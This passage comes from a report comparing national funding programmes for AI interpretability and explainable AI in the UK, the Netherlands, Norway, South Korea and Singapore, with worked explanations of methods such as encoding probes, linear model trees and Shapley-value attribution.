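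The institute gave no reason. The simplest explanation is that the first round had used up the money, which would fit the institute's later statement that it had awarded over £27 million. The institute had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their ideas for a future round, but the 41 rejected teams from the shortlist could not reapply as planned. Each had spent several weeks improving a proposal with the institute's help.

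The institute has also run smaller programmes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, with up to £200,000 per project for researchers in Britain and abroad. But a professor can't plan a research group around programmes that may not reopen, whereas AI Forge at least has a published plan for regular calls.

### EPSRC's call for explainable AI

EPSRC is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that brings together Britain's research councils and also backs the Alignment Project. EPSRC's call opened on 11 August 2026, with a deadline of 20 October. The call is a pilot, and UKRI hopes to follow it with calls on other AI subjects if there is money.

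EPSRC uses "explainable AI" very broadly. The examples in UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* include mechanistic interpretability, explanations for users with different levels of expertise, and models designed to be understandable from the start. Researchers can also study the steps an AI agent takes or ways to measure how uncertain a model's answer is. The number of awards for mechanistic work will therefore depend on who applies.

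Projects must be mainly technical. EPSRC is interested in how different audiences understand explanations, but it won't fund projects that are mostly social science, law, policy or ethics. This is a pity, because the most useful findings from DARPA's programme were about people. The psychologists who designed that programme's measures would probably have needed a technical partner to win an award here.

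EPSRC wants speculative ideas and accepts that many will fail. It doesn't expect a new AI model or a company within two years, and it won't support small improvements or the continuation of existing projects. Applicants have to explain why they couldn't get the money elsewhere. DARPA, by contrast, required its explainable AI teams to build working systems and submit them for evaluation.

The timetable is stricter. Every project must start on 1 February 2027 and finish within 24 months. EPSRC will extend a project only for reasons to do with people, not because an experiment took longer than expected. Reviewers will be working throughout November, so successful applicants may have only a few weeks to hire someone. A professor who already employs a suitable researcher has a clear advantage, although EPSRC also lets project leaders spend more of their own time than usual on the work.

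### Full economic cost

The UK Energy Research Centre's notice *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists a total fund of £12.05 million and a maximum award of £602,500. That is enough for exactly 20 awards at the maximum, or more if some are smaller. UKRI also expects about 20 awards, according to its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026).

Both figures are larger than the amount the government will pay, because they refer to the full economic cost. This covers everything a project uses, including the researchers' salaries, the project leader's time, travel, computing, and a share of the university's buildings and administration. UKRI pays 80% of this cost and the university must cover the rest.

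For a project of the maximum size, the calculation is:

- Full economic cost: £602,500
- UKRI pays 80%: £482,000
- The university pays 20%: £120,500

If EPSRC makes 20 such awards, UKRI will pay £9.64 million, consistent with its stated investment of up to £10 million, and the universities will contribute £2.41 million. A university that wins three awards must find £361,500 over two years. Reviewers are not allowed to favour a university that offers more than its 20%, which gives poorer universities some protection, but a university in financial trouble may discourage its staff from applying.

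The Alignment Project pays 100% of the costs it accepts, but the only overheads it covers are those that directly support the research. EPSRC pays 80% of full economic cost, which includes a wider share of the university's running costs. If both funders accepted all £500,000 of a project's costs, the Alignment Project would pay £500,000 and EPSRC would pay £400,000. If £60,000 of that total were general overheads that the Alignment Project refused, it would pay £440,000, reducing the difference from £100,000 to £40,000.

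### Applicants as reviewers

EPSRC will ask the applicants to judge each other's proposals, a method called distributed peer review. Each team will have three weeks to score and comment on about eight proposals, and two members can share the work. EPSRC will then rank the proposals by their reviews. There will be no panel discussion, and applicants won't be able to reply to criticism.

The method is fast and provides plenty of reviewers. If 200 teams applied, they would write about 1,600 reviews, and 20 awards would mean a success rate of 10%. A team that misses the deadline for its reviews loses its chance of funding.

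Applicants who review each other's proposals could mark down their rivals. To remove the direct incentive to do this, EPSRC divides the reviewers into pools and assigns proposals so that a reviewer's scores can't affect the rank of her own proposal. Its staff will also discard reviews that show bias or give no evidence for a score. A reviewer may still dislike an approach that competes with hers.

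The effect on risky ideas worries me more, because the call is meant to fund them. Reviewers often disagree about unusual proposals. If the ranking depends on average scores, a project that four reviewers love and four think impossible may lose to one that all eight find quite good. A panel could discuss the disagreement. EPSRC has tried to compensate by making risk and reward one of the criteria, and UKRI can adjust the final selection to balance the subjects it funds.

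Reviewing is also extra work for people who may have little time. UKRI acknowledges that this could be harder on parents and carers, so it shortened the application and the reviews. In a margin comment left in the published assessment, one official doubted that this would help and expected applicants to "agonise" over fitting their ideas into the shorter form.

### How the two funds differ

| | Alignment Project, first round | EPSRC explainable AI call |
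|---|---|---|
| Who can lead | Researchers in any country, at universities, non-profits or companies | Researchers at eligible UK institutions |
| Award | £50,000 to £1 million, sometimes more | Up to £602,500, of which UKRI pays £482,000 |
| Selection | Institute staff, then an independent panel and a selection board | Other applicants, with the final decision by UKRI |
| Computing | Cloud credits available in addition to cash | Teams include it in their budget |
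| Companies | Fund the programme and may score proposals | May join individual projects as partners |
| Doctoral students | Paid for work during the project | No studentships |

A team on the Alignment Project can ask for computing credits from Amazon, while an EPSRC team has to pay for computing out of the same budget as its salaries. EPSRC also won't buy any piece of equipment worth more than £25,000. Its call will therefore suit mathematical work and experiments on small models, which need less computing, better than research on the largest open-weight models, unless a company or another facility provides the computing.

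Under EPSRC's rules, a company can give a project cash, staff time, data or equipment. It must state the value of its contribution and explain in a letter what it hopes to gain. Companies don't choose which projects the programme funds, but one company can still have a lot of influence over a project that depends on its data. Reviewers can at least see the relationship before they score the proposal.

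### What Britain gets

The three projects the institute features include teams from Yale, MIT and Stanford. Funding teams abroad makes sense if the aim is to solve alignment, since a good lie detector is equally useful to Britain wherever it is invented, but it does little to train researchers at British universities. The British government benefits more directly through the institute's own staff, who advise the projects and see their results early. They can use what they learn when they test models or advise ministers.

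EPSRC's money will stay almost entirely in Britain. Researchers abroad can be co-leaders only under agreements with the Research Council of Norway or IIASA, an international research institute in Austria. Other foreign collaborators must join as partners. UKRI wants Britain to become an "AI maker rather than AI taker". It particularly encourages early and mid-career researchers to apply, and wants to spread its AI funding more widely around the country.

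UKRI hopes that smaller awards will attract younger researchers, though there is no quota for them, and plans to survey all applicants to find out whether this worked. The winners will meet at two annual workshops, which may help people at universities with no other interpretability group. The largest award is £241,000 a year, or about $320,000 at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift. That is more than two and a half times the annual value of Ding's NSF grant at Tulane, but about a fifth of the limit for an AI Forge project.

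An award of this size can pay for one or two experienced researchers and part of a professor's time. EPSRC excludes doctoral studentships, which leaves the training of new researchers to other British programmes. The projects must end by the start of February 2029, and successful ones will then have to compete for ordinary grants.

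## Dutch and Norwegian consortia of universities and companies

In the Netherlands, a group of interpretability researchers used a programme designed for consortia with outside partners, whereas British universities can apply to EPSRC's explainable AI call with or without a company. The Dutch project, InDeep, was planned to run from mid-2021 to mid-2026 and joined five universities with organisations such as the telecoms operator KPN and Chordify, a service that works out the chords of songs. Norway's EXAIGON project worked on explainable AI for industry from 2020 to 2024. Projects like these have to reconcile a company's interest in why its own product did something with researchers' interest in findings that also hold for other people's models.

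### How InDeep won its grant

The Dutch research council, NWO, funded InDeep through a programme for consortia in every field of science. NWO published its *Call for proposals Nationale Wetenschapsagenda Onderzoek op Routes door Consortia* (2019) in March of that year. Applicants first submitted a short preliminary proposal. Fit with the programme counted for 75% of the ranking at that stage and scientific importance for 25%, according to the University of Twente's *NWA-ORC call 2019 webinar on 28th March* (2019). Full proposals, referees' reports and interviews followed. NWO then paused the round because of Covid-19 and revised the timetable, as its *Besluit van de raad van bestuur* (2020) records. InDeep started more than two years after the call opened, which is a long time for a small company to stay committed to providing staff.

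InDeep won €1.9 million in an unusually mixed competition. Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Nationale Wetenschapsagenda*, the official list of awards, contains 21 projects worth almost €80 million, on subjects including tigers in Nepal, the Roman frontier, black holes and a quantum computer. InDeep is listed under a Dutch title that means "Black boxes from the deep: how we can understand and improve artificial intelligence". Its grant is about €380,000 a year, shared by five universities: Amsterdam (the project leader), Tilburg, Groningen, Radboud in Nijmegen and the Vrije Universiteit (VU) in Amsterdam.

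Ranking a study of language models against a study of tigers on scientific grounds is hard, so NWO had some reason to put more weight on fit. The weighting also affects who applies. For the following round, NWO asked for interdisciplinary consortia that cover the whole "knowledge chain" and include groups from outside the universities (slides in NIOZ's *Matchmaking meetings*, 2020). A team that only wanted to trace circuits in a model would have struggled to meet these requirements. InDeep's partners included muZIEum, a museum about visual impairment, and its plans included concerts, debates and nights in the museum.

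### What the partners gave

According to slides from NIOZ, partners in the round after InDeep's had to contribute between 10% and 49% of a project's budget, in cash or in kind. If the same limits had applied to InDeep and NWO had paid the rest, a grant of €1.9 million would have meant a contribution of between €211,000 and about €1.8 million from the partners. The official list names twelve organisations besides the universities, so an equal split of the lower sum would be less than €18,000 each over the whole project.

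InterpretingDL's *InDeep*, the project page of the researchers' network, describes the partners' contributions as in kind and gives no value for them. In-kind contributions make a low minimum easy to meet. If a company lends an engineer for one day a month and values her time at €800 a day, it contributes €9,600 a year, or €48,000 over five years. Five such companies would exceed a 10% minimum without paying any cash. The engineer's help may be worth more than that to a doctoral student who needs to understand a real system, but the accounts would look the same if she spent the day in meetings.

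The network's page lists ten partners rather than twelve, omitting Hugging Face and a Dutch foundation for open speech technology. They may have left, or their role may have been too loose to be listed. Either way, a funder that wants to know what companies contributed needs a record from the end of the project as well as the list from the application.

### What a consortium agreement has to settle

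Consortium members normally sign an agreement before the research starts. It usually separates what each partner already owns, such as data, software and patents, from what the project produces. Partners keep what they already own and let the others use it only for the project. The organisation that produces a result usually owns it, and companies often ask for a licence or the first chance to buy one.

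Agreeing on what to publish is harder. Suppose a doctoral student tests explanations on a model owned by Textkernel, an InDeep partner that makes software for matching CVs to jobs. She needs to publish the test for her doctorate, but the company can't let her publish the CVs and may not want rivals to know where its model fails. A common compromise gives the company a few weeks to read the paper before submission. It can ask her to remove confidential details or to wait briefly while it applies for a patent, but it can't forbid publication just because the result is embarrassing. The student could also repeat the test on a public data set so that other researchers can check it.

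InDeep's agreement does not appear to be public, but its researchers have been able to publish. InDeep's *Publications* (2023), a list the project has kept up to date, includes 21 papers for 2025 alone, many of them from the main conferences on language and speech technology. The project also promised software packages and online demonstrations. This publication record is better evidence of academic freedom than a contract clause would be, although it can't show whether researchers avoided writing some papers because a partner might object.

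### Products as test cases

InDeep tried to turn its partners' wish for explanations of their own products into a general research question. Radboud University's *InDeep* describes the core of the project as finding out which classes of applications need which methods of analysis. Each partner's product is then one of several test cases. If a method helps with legal documents but fails on music, the company with the legal documents can use it, and the researchers learn where it works.

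The project sorted these applications into three kinds of task, which InDeep describes on its website:

- "Justification" tasks give users meaningful feedback on a decision, for example in searching legal or medical documents.
- "Augmentation" tasks add knowledge from outside deep learning to improve a model, for example in machine translation.
- "Interaction" tasks let users change how a system works, for example by adapting speech recognition to an unusual accent.

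Only the justification tasks are close to explainable AI in DARPA's sense. The other two may make a company's product work better, which gives the company a reason to care about interpretability even if its customers never ask for an explanation. InDeep also planned master classes for industry, which can serve many firms at once without requiring a student to spend a year on one firm's software.

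The publications suggest that the researchers kept most of their freedom. Of the 21 papers from 2025, two have subjects visibly close to a partner's business. One is on translating the locations of floods in news articles, and the partners included the company FloodTags. The other, *FretboardFlow*, uses two models to choose how to play chords on a guitar, which would suit Chordify. The list doesn't show whether either company adopted the work. Neither paper is obviously about interpretability. InDeep may therefore have handled the conflict partly by doing some work that was useful to partners and other work that explained models, with less overlap than hoped for in the proposal. Partners may also have used findings in ways that never led to a paper.

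The same list shows how much grant-funded research can change along with its field. The researchers applied in 2019, when few companies had a large language model in a product. By 2025, the researchers were publishing on how to steer these models and estimate their confidence. DARPA's contracts had given its explainable AI teams much less room to make such a change.

### From decoding to encoding

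One of the project's later papers deals with a weakness of probes, the simple classifiers that beat sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's tests. Researchers often train a probe to read a property from a model's internal activity, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the property is called "decodable". But a good probe will succeed even when the information makes up a tiny part of the activity.

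*Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the direction. An "encoding probe" starts with properties that the researcher already knows and tries to reconstruct the model's activity from them. In a simple linear version, she describes each word by a list of numbers, f, which covers things like its position in the sentence and its part of speech. She also records the model's activity for that word, h, which is another, much longer list of numbers. She then looks for the weights W and b that make the reconstruction

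ĥ = Wf + b

as close as possible to the real activity over many words. To see how well this has worked, she takes words that she didn't use for the fitting and calculates

R² = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activity. A value of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that she could have done as well by guessing the average every time.

She can now remove one property and fit the equation again. Suppose R² is 0.60 with all the properties and 0.59 without part of speech. Part of speech then adds only one percentage point to what the other properties explain, even if an ordinary probe can pick out nouns almost perfectly. This method shows how much a property adds, which decoding does not. Overlapping properties are a problem, though, because a word's position and its grammatical role often go together and either can stand in for the other. Like an ordinary probe,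 the method shows only a correlation, so she would still need an experiment like the Texas one to find out whether the model uses the information.

The paper acknowledges SURF, the Dutch universities' computing organisation, for help with the national supercomputer Snellius. Some of the public support for the research therefore came from outside the grant, as with NDIF in the United States.

### Speech, and Dutch

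InDeep's most distinctive work was probably on speech, which most interpretability research ignores. According to InDeep's *Our research*, the Amsterdam group published a series of papers between 2023 and 2025 on models that recognise or produce speech, adapting methods from text and developing new ones. One of these, Value Zeroing, blocks what one part of the input contributes to the model's representation of another part and measures how much that representation changes.

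Interpretability methods for text don't transfer easily to speech. A language model receives separate words or pieces of words, while a speech model typically receives 16,000 measurements a second with no gaps between the words. To find out which part of a recording led the model to its answer, a researcher can silence one part and check whether the answer changes. If she silences a hundredth of a second, the answer may stay the same because the neighbouring sound carries the same information. If she silences a whole word, she can't tell which sound in it mattered. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues examined how reliable such methods are in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025). A company needs to know this before it shows customers a recording with the supposedly important parts highlighted.

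Some of the work was on Dutch itself. One paper examined what speech models learn about Dutch and what they gain from training on Dutch in particular. Another introduced a test made of pairs of Dutch sentences that differ in a single point of grammar. A model that assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in each pair has learned the rule. Researchers in California have little reason to build such a test, so a small country that wants to know how well foreign models handle its language will have to pay for much of this work itself. The people who do it learn methods they can use on any model.

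InDeep's *Members* lists nine principal investigators and a postdoc, Martijn Bentum, who divided his time between Radboud and Tilburg. The number of doctoral students is less clear. The list of publications seems to print members' names in bold, and seven more people appear that way in 2025. Kamp's *Interpretability in Natural Language Processing* adds Kamp himself, a doctoral candidate at the VU who studied biases in language models and in the methods meant to explain them. That makes at least nine researchers below the level of principal investigator, though the grant may not have paid for all of them.

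### EXAIGON's explanations for a docking ship

EXAIGON ("explainable AI systems for gradual industry adoption") was based at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. NTNU's *Research projects* lists Anastasios Lekkas and Helge Langseth as its leaders. NTNU's *EXAIGON* advertised four doctoral positions in spring 2020, on explainable AI for critical applications. The page describes the project's aims as research and "competence building", which gives training more prominence than DARPA did. It doesn't state the budget. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, worked on making image recognition more reliable for self-driving cars. The project's foreign collaborators were the universities of Wisconsin-Madison and Melbourne.

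Lekkas's group worked on ships during the same years. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, studied a neural network that docks a vessel in a simulation. The network had learned by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving a score for the results. It receives the state of the vessel and sets five control inputs. An operator watching the vessel approach a quay would want to know why the network has just increased the thrust, and would have only seconds to take in the answer.

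SHAP and LIME, two standard explanation methods, have drawbacks on a moving vessel. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the inputs by testing different combinations of them. Ten inputs have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, so SHAP usually works from a sample, and even that can be too slow. LIME fits a simple model around one decision, and its explanation may not hold once the vessel has moved a few metres.

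Gjærum and colleagues instead built a "linear model tree" that imitates the network. The tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the vessel's state, such as whether it is less than 20 metres from the quay. The answers lead to one of many regions, and each region has its own simple equation for the control inputs:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here u is one control input, the x's are measurements such as distance and speed, and the w's are weights for that region. With invented numbers, the equation near the quay might be u = 0.4 × distance − 2 × speed. At a distance of 10 metres and a speed of 1.5 metres per second, distance contributes +4 and speed contributes −3, so u is 1. The operator can see that the remaining distance raises the thrust and the current speed lowers it. The computer needs only a few comparisons and a short sum to calculate u.

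The network steers the vessel while the tree runs beside it to supply explanations. DARPA would have called this model induction. As usual with this method, the explanations describe the tree, not the network. Because both run at once, though, a computer can continuously compare their outputs and warn the operator when they differ. Even when the outputs match, the tree could have reached the same number for different reasons. A tree with more regions will imitate the network more closely but is harder to read as a whole.

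The group later compared all three methods on a docking agent in *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking*, and adapted the display to different users in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022). Gjærum and colleagues suggest that the trees could help with digital assurance of autonomous ships. This use is plausible, but results in simulation fall far short of adoption by a shipyard or a classification society.

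Docking is a good subject for a project with industrial partners because many companies share the problem and it isn't proprietary to any of them. A student can publish every detail of a simulated vessel, and a shipping company can still see its own problem in the results. The company would then have to finish the work on its own ship, with its own data.

### A smaller project in Bergen

The funding is clearer for another Norwegian project, at the University of Bergen. According to the university's *Project "Machine Teaching for Explainable AI" funded by Research Council*, the Research Council of Norway gave the project NOK 10 million, a little under €1 million. The university works with an AI institute in Valencia and two companies, the oil and gas producer Equinor and the power company Eviny. It lists at least three of the companies' employees as project members.

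Machine teaching looks for the smallest set of examples from which a learner can work out a rule. Suppose a model raises an alarm whenever a pump's temperature goes above 80 degrees. A hundred random readings might leave an engineer unsure of the limit. She could work it out almost exactly from two well-chosen readings, 79 degrees with no alarm and 81 degrees with an alarm, provided she already suspects that there is a single limit. The Rutgers team in DARPA's programme used the same principle to choose medical images for radiologists. Because the theory is general, a university can develop it while a company applies it to its own pumps.

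### After the grants

InDeep's researchers were still publishing in May 2026, shortly before their project was due to end. No successor of similar size appears to have followed, but the group doesn't depend entirely on one. Its members already belonged to a network, InterpretingDL, and several had other grants. Alishahi and Chrupała of Tilburg had helped organise the first international workshop on interpreting language models in 2018, before NWO opened its call. The grant paid experienced people to work together, and they can apply together again. There is no public account of where their students went.

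In Trondheim, NTNU still has an explainable AI group that includes Lekkas and Langseth. The group lists its former doctoral students, including Gjærum, who defended her thesis in 2023, and three people who defended theirs in 2025, but doesn't give their later jobs. It reports that there are no university-level courses on explainable AI and is developing an introductory one with support from SpareBank 1 SMN, a regional bank. A four-year project can evidently train specialists without producing a course for later students, so funders that also want a course would do well to request one.

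The bank's money arrived as EXAIGON was ending. NTNU's *AURA* describes a gift of NOK 40 million over five years, announced in 2024, for responsible AI, work against financial crime, and training for businesses in central Norway. The gift is four times the size of the Bergen grant and keeps researchers employed in the region, but the bank's interest in financial crime will draw some of them away from interpretability work on ships or language models.

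NTNU also wanted a national centre. Its sketch for one, *X*I*, proposed to explain the results of AI systems and to examine the mechanisms of both artificial and biological networks, with neuroscientists and psychologists among the partners. The Research Council of Norway treated such sketches as the basis for later applications. It then created several national AI centres and will give each up to NOK 200 million over five years, twenty times the Bergen award.

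Explainability is part of this new system, mostly within broader subjects. NR, the Norwegian Computing Center, develops methods for explaining AI with industrial partners and through TRUST, a national centre for trustworthy AI. Shipping has its own centre, with NOK 100 million from the Research Council. The Research Council of Norway's *NOK 100 million for the world's first maritime research centre* lists 21 companies as partners, including Equinor, the technology group Kongsberg and DNV, which certifies ships.

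## National centres at universities in South Korea and Singapore

South Korea and Singapore each chose one university to host a national centre, with a director and several years of funding, whereas the Dutch and Norwegian consortia brought together professors who kept their own laboratories and other grants. The Korean centre works only on explainable AI, while Singapore's covers AI safety along with privacy, digital identity and secure computing. Interpretability projects there have to compete with work in all these areas.

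### A Korean centre that moved with its director

In 2017 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT chose the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) to lead a project on AI that explains its decisions. Jaesik Choi, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, became director of the new Explainable Artificial Intelligence Center. The money came from a 170-billion-won national AI programme.

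According to UNIST, the state offered up to 15 billion won for July 2017 to December 2021, and the city of Ulsan promised 100 million won a year for four years. Korea Biomedical Review put the state's share at $13.7 million. (UNIST's English announcement gives a tenth of that sum, apparently by mistake.) The $13.7 million comes to about $3 million a year, twice the average for a team in DARPA's programme of the same years, although UNIST had to share it with four other universities and a company. When UNIST won the project, it named its partners as Korea University, Yonsei University's health system, the AI company AItrics and KAIST, a national science university in Daejeon.

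UNIST promised software that could diagnose pancreatic cancer or dementia and explain the diagnosis, as well as reports explaining decisions to buy or sell shares. Ulsan, a city of shipyards and refineries, contributed money because it hoped that forecasts of raw-material prices would help local companies such as Hyundai Heavy Industries and SK Energy.

Choi moved to KAIST in September 2019, about halfway through the project, according to a speaker's biography. KAIST now hosts the centre. The ministry lost little, since KAIST was already a partner, but Ulsan, which had helped to plan the centre, lost it to another city. Ulsan had promised less than 3% of the money, so it probably had little say, and it is unclear whether it kept paying. A city that wants to keep expertise would do better to fund permanent posts at its university than to contribute to a project that can follow its director.

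The second project began in April 2022, three months after the first ended, and runs to December 2026. KAIST reports 13 billion won for those 57 months, almost a fifth less per year than the first project's maximum. In slides for a talk, *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Choi (2025) puts the government's investment in explainable AI at 45 billion won ($32.6 million). The centre's two projects account for at most 28 billion won of that. Other Korean groups presumably received the rest, but Choi doesn't break down the total.

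### Dividing credit among overlapping inputs

SHAP, one of the explanation methods the Norwegian ship researchers tried, ranks a model's inputs by estimating their Shapley values. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is their fair share of the team's winnings.

Let v(S) be the model's output when it receives only the inputs in the set S. The Shapley value of input i is the average difference that i makes when someone adds it to a set of other inputs:

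φᵢ = Σ w(s) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(s) = 1 / (n × C(n−1, s))

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. There are n inputs, and s of them are in S. C(n−1, s) is the number of possible sets of that size. The weights w(s) make every size of set count equally.

Wonjoon Chang, Myeongjin Lee and Choi published a criticism of this formula in 2025. They first rewrote it to show how pairs of inputs affect each other. The interaction between inputs i and j, when the model already has the inputs in a set T, is

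Iᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

It is positive if the two achieve more together than separately, and negative if they overlap. They then proved that the Shapley value equals what the input achieves alone plus a weighted sum of its interactions:

φᵢ = v({i}) − v(∅) + Σ w(t) × Iᵢⱼ(T)

The sum covers every other input j and every set T that contains neither i nor j, and t is the number of inputs in T.

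Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of kidney injury from creatinine (a waste product in the blood), eGFR (a measure of kidney function that laboratories usually calculate from creatinine) and blood pressure. In this invented example, either creatinine or eGFR alone raises the risk score by 0.4, and both together also raise it by only 0.4 because they carry the same information. Blood pressure adds 0.3 regardless of which other inputs the model has.

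The interaction between creatinine and eGFR is 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0 = −0.4, with or without blood pressure. The weights are 1/3 and 1/6, so creatinine's Shapley value is 0.4 − 0.4 × (1/3 + 1/6) = 0.2. eGFR also gets 0.2 and blood pressure gets 0.3, so blood pressure ranks first, even though creatinine alone would have moved the score further.

To fix this, Chang, Lee and Choi count only the positive interactions, replacing Iᵢⱼ(T) with max(Iᵢⱼ(T), 0). Creatinine and eGFR now get 0.4 each, more than blood pressure's 0.3. To test the method, they gave models the highest-ranked inputs first and checked how soon the models returned to their original decision. Choi reports that this took far fewer inputs than with other rankings, though the text of his slides gives no number.

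With the new method, the three credits add up to 1.1, although the score rose by only 0.7, so a doctor can't read them as shares of the result. The method can also rank a redundant input second. In this example, the top two inputs, creatinine and eGFR, together recover 0.4 of the 0.7 increase, whereas the top two Shapley inputs would recover all of it. The new method seems best for finding an input that could have driven the decision by itself.

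### Circuits in image models

Choi's group also studies the internal workings of models. In 2025, Dahee Kwon, Sehyun Lee and Choi developed a method for finding the chains of neurons that carry each concept in a single image. One score for the link between two neurons measures how much muting the earlier neuron changes the later one's activity. The other measures how much the images that most excite each neuron overlap.

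The first score tests for a causal connection, and the second checks whether the connected neurons respond to similar things. The method extracted separate circuits from one picture for a flag, the sky and a clock. The researchers also used it to examine wrong answers, and linked one model's mistake to a blue tone and another's to a circular shape.

This is mechanistic interpretability under the Korean government's older label, but most of the examples in Choi's slides are image models. He presents Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude as background, and ends by asking whether researchers can identify what a language model's internal units do and control or correct those that malfunction. The centre has studied similar questions in smaller models for eight years, but has yet to show how much of that experience applies to language models.

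### Predicting kidney injury

KAIST and a hospital built a system that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, 48 hours ahead. The system uses patients' blood tests, vital signs, operations and prescriptions. Choi's laboratory wants it to identify risk factors that a doctor can still change.

The researchers used explanations to improve the model as well as to inform doctors. They compared what the model had learned about kidney injury with what doctors know, and looked for gaps. For example, some drugs raise blood pressure, so the same reading means something different in a patient who takes them. The team added a yes-or-no input for whether a patient takes drugs with relevant side effects.

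Choi compares the system with two specialists, four other physicians and five medical students. Recall is the share of real cases they predicted, and precision is the share of their warnings that were right. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Recall | Precision | False alarms per 100 real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 32% | 47% | 36 |
| Physicians | 77% | 28% | 198 |
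| Medical students | 60% | 33% | 122 |
| AI system | 71% | 38% | 116 |

The system clearly beat the students. It missed a few more cases than the physicians but raised far fewer false alarms, which matters on a busy ward. The specialists were much more cautious about flagging cases and missed two thirds of them. With only eleven people, one unusually cautious specialist could have produced much of that difference.

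The comparison also tests only the predictions, not the explanations. Choi's group has made the explanations easier to read by replacing a bare ranking of inputs with statements, for example that creatinine matters because its value is abnormal. But Choi does not report here an experiment like those of DARPA's teams, who gave explanations to some users and not to others, so it is still unknown whether the explanations help doctors make better decisions.

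### Software for people who aren't experts

The second project's main product is a free tool that inspects a user's model, suggests explanation methods that will work with it, runs them and ranks the results. KAIST released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which AI Forge also uses, and reports medical applications with other institutions.

The tool scores each explanation on correctness (whether it describes the model accurately), continuity (whether similar inputs get similar explanations) and compactness. The user decides how much each counts. This is convenient, but a short and consistent explanation can still be wrong, and a user without expertise may put compactness first. Correctness would be better as a minimum requirement than as one of three preferences.

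### INEEJI

Choi is also chief executive of INEEJI, a company that started in January 2019, eighteen months into the first project. Its software predicts how an industrial process will behave, recommends settings and explains the recommendations to the operator. If the software recommends less fuel because of one temperature reading, for example, an operator who knows the sensor is faulty can ignore the advice.

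Choi's list of INEEJI's sites includes a blast furnace, a glass-melting furnace, semiconductor assembly and a process for making battery cathodes. He reports that prediction error fell by 75% in one application, which uses the temperature and flow rate in an industrial column. He also cites SK Innovation's "smart plant" in Ulsan, which the company expected in 2024 to save more than 10 billion won a year. SK Innovation is the parent of SK Energy, so the city may have got some of the industrial benefit it hoped for in 2017. But the figure is a forecast, and Choi doesn't say what INEEJI contributed to the plant. Better predictions could also account for most of the savings, with the explanations adding little.

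The company gives the centre's research a direct route into factories, which DARPA's software library seems to have lacked. But Choi also decides what a public laboratory studies while running a business that can profit from the results. He may handle this well, but the ministry shouldn't have to rely on that. It could ask someone outside the centre to approve any licence or contract between the centre and the company.

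### Singapore's Digital Trust Centre

In June 2022, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, appointed Nanyang Technological University (NTU) to set up a national Digital Trust Centre, as EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies* reports. IMDA and the National Research Foundation gave the centre S$50 million for five years from October 2022, according to its *About Us* page. That is about US$39 million, or nearly US$8 million a year, more than twice the Korean centre's original budget.

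The government later designated the centre as Singapore's AI Safety Institute. According to the institute's *About Us* page, IMDA sets policy and deals with foreign governments, while the university's centre leads the technical work with IMDA's help. The page lists no separate budget for the institute, only the S$50 million that the centre already had for a wider purpose.

Much of the institute's work is testing. It checks whether models remain safe in languages other than English, and it worked with South Korea's AI safety institute to test whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks. It also studies the effects of AI on people, such as emotional dependence.

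### Grants to other institutions

The centre has funded outside researchers through two competitions. The first, the Digital Trust Centre's 2023 *Research Grant Call*, was for universities and research institutes in Singapore. It offered up to S$2 million per project for up to three years, with 30% for indirect costs. Applicants could propose work on explaining a model's inner mechanics, but also on encryption, digital wallets or blockchain.

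The second, the Digital Trust Centre's 2024 *Innovation Grant Call*, required a partner company with a presence in Singapore. A team could get up to S$1 million for 12 months, all of which went to the university or institute. The company had to lend staff and could also contribute cash, and the amount of cash determined who would own the resulting intellectual property. This rule settles in advance a question that a consortium usually has to negotiate. Depending on how much cash is required, it could also let a company buy rights to work that the public mostly paid for.

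Successful teams could start about six months after the deadline at the earliest, and projects lasted a year. The grant did not cover research scholarships.

### How much of it is interpretability

The Digital Trust Centre's *Grant Calls* lists 17 funded projects, one of which has explainable AI in its title. That project, at the National University of Singapore (NUS), develops ways to evaluate explanations at scale. A project at Singapore Management University on using causality to safeguard large models may overlap with interpretability. The others cover subjects such as privacy in hospitals, blockchain tokens and ships' fuel consumption.

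If the explainability project received the maximum of S$2 million, that was 4% of the centre's budget. The project may have received less, since NUS's *External Grants* lists another of the centre's awards at S$1.3 million.

The institute also does its own research. In 2025, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Our Work* listed "explainability and interpretability" among its topics, along with making models forget information and mathematical proofs of safety. NTU's *TAISP Talk on Mechanistic Interpretability with Clement Neo* (2025) describes a lecture to students by one of the institute's researchers on what happens inside language models. However, the institute's 2026 account of its main work lists testing, social effects and international partnerships. Interpretability is evidently a small part of its work, though no published budget shows its share.

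### The national plan of January 2026

*Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, announces over S$1 billion for AI research from 2025 to 2030. This is more than S$200 million a year, or twenty times the Digital Trust Centre's annual budget. An earlier round provided more than S$500 million between 2019 and 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years*.

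Part of the money will create new research centres in public institutions. Their four priorities are responsible AI, AI that uses fewer resources, new methods, and general-purpose AI. The announcement doesn't mention interpretability, which would fit most easily under responsible AI. CNA's *Singapore to invest more than S$1 billion in national AI research plan* (2026) explains responsible AI as safeguarding against the risks of AI and protecting AI systems from exploitation, which a centre could do without studying how models work internally.

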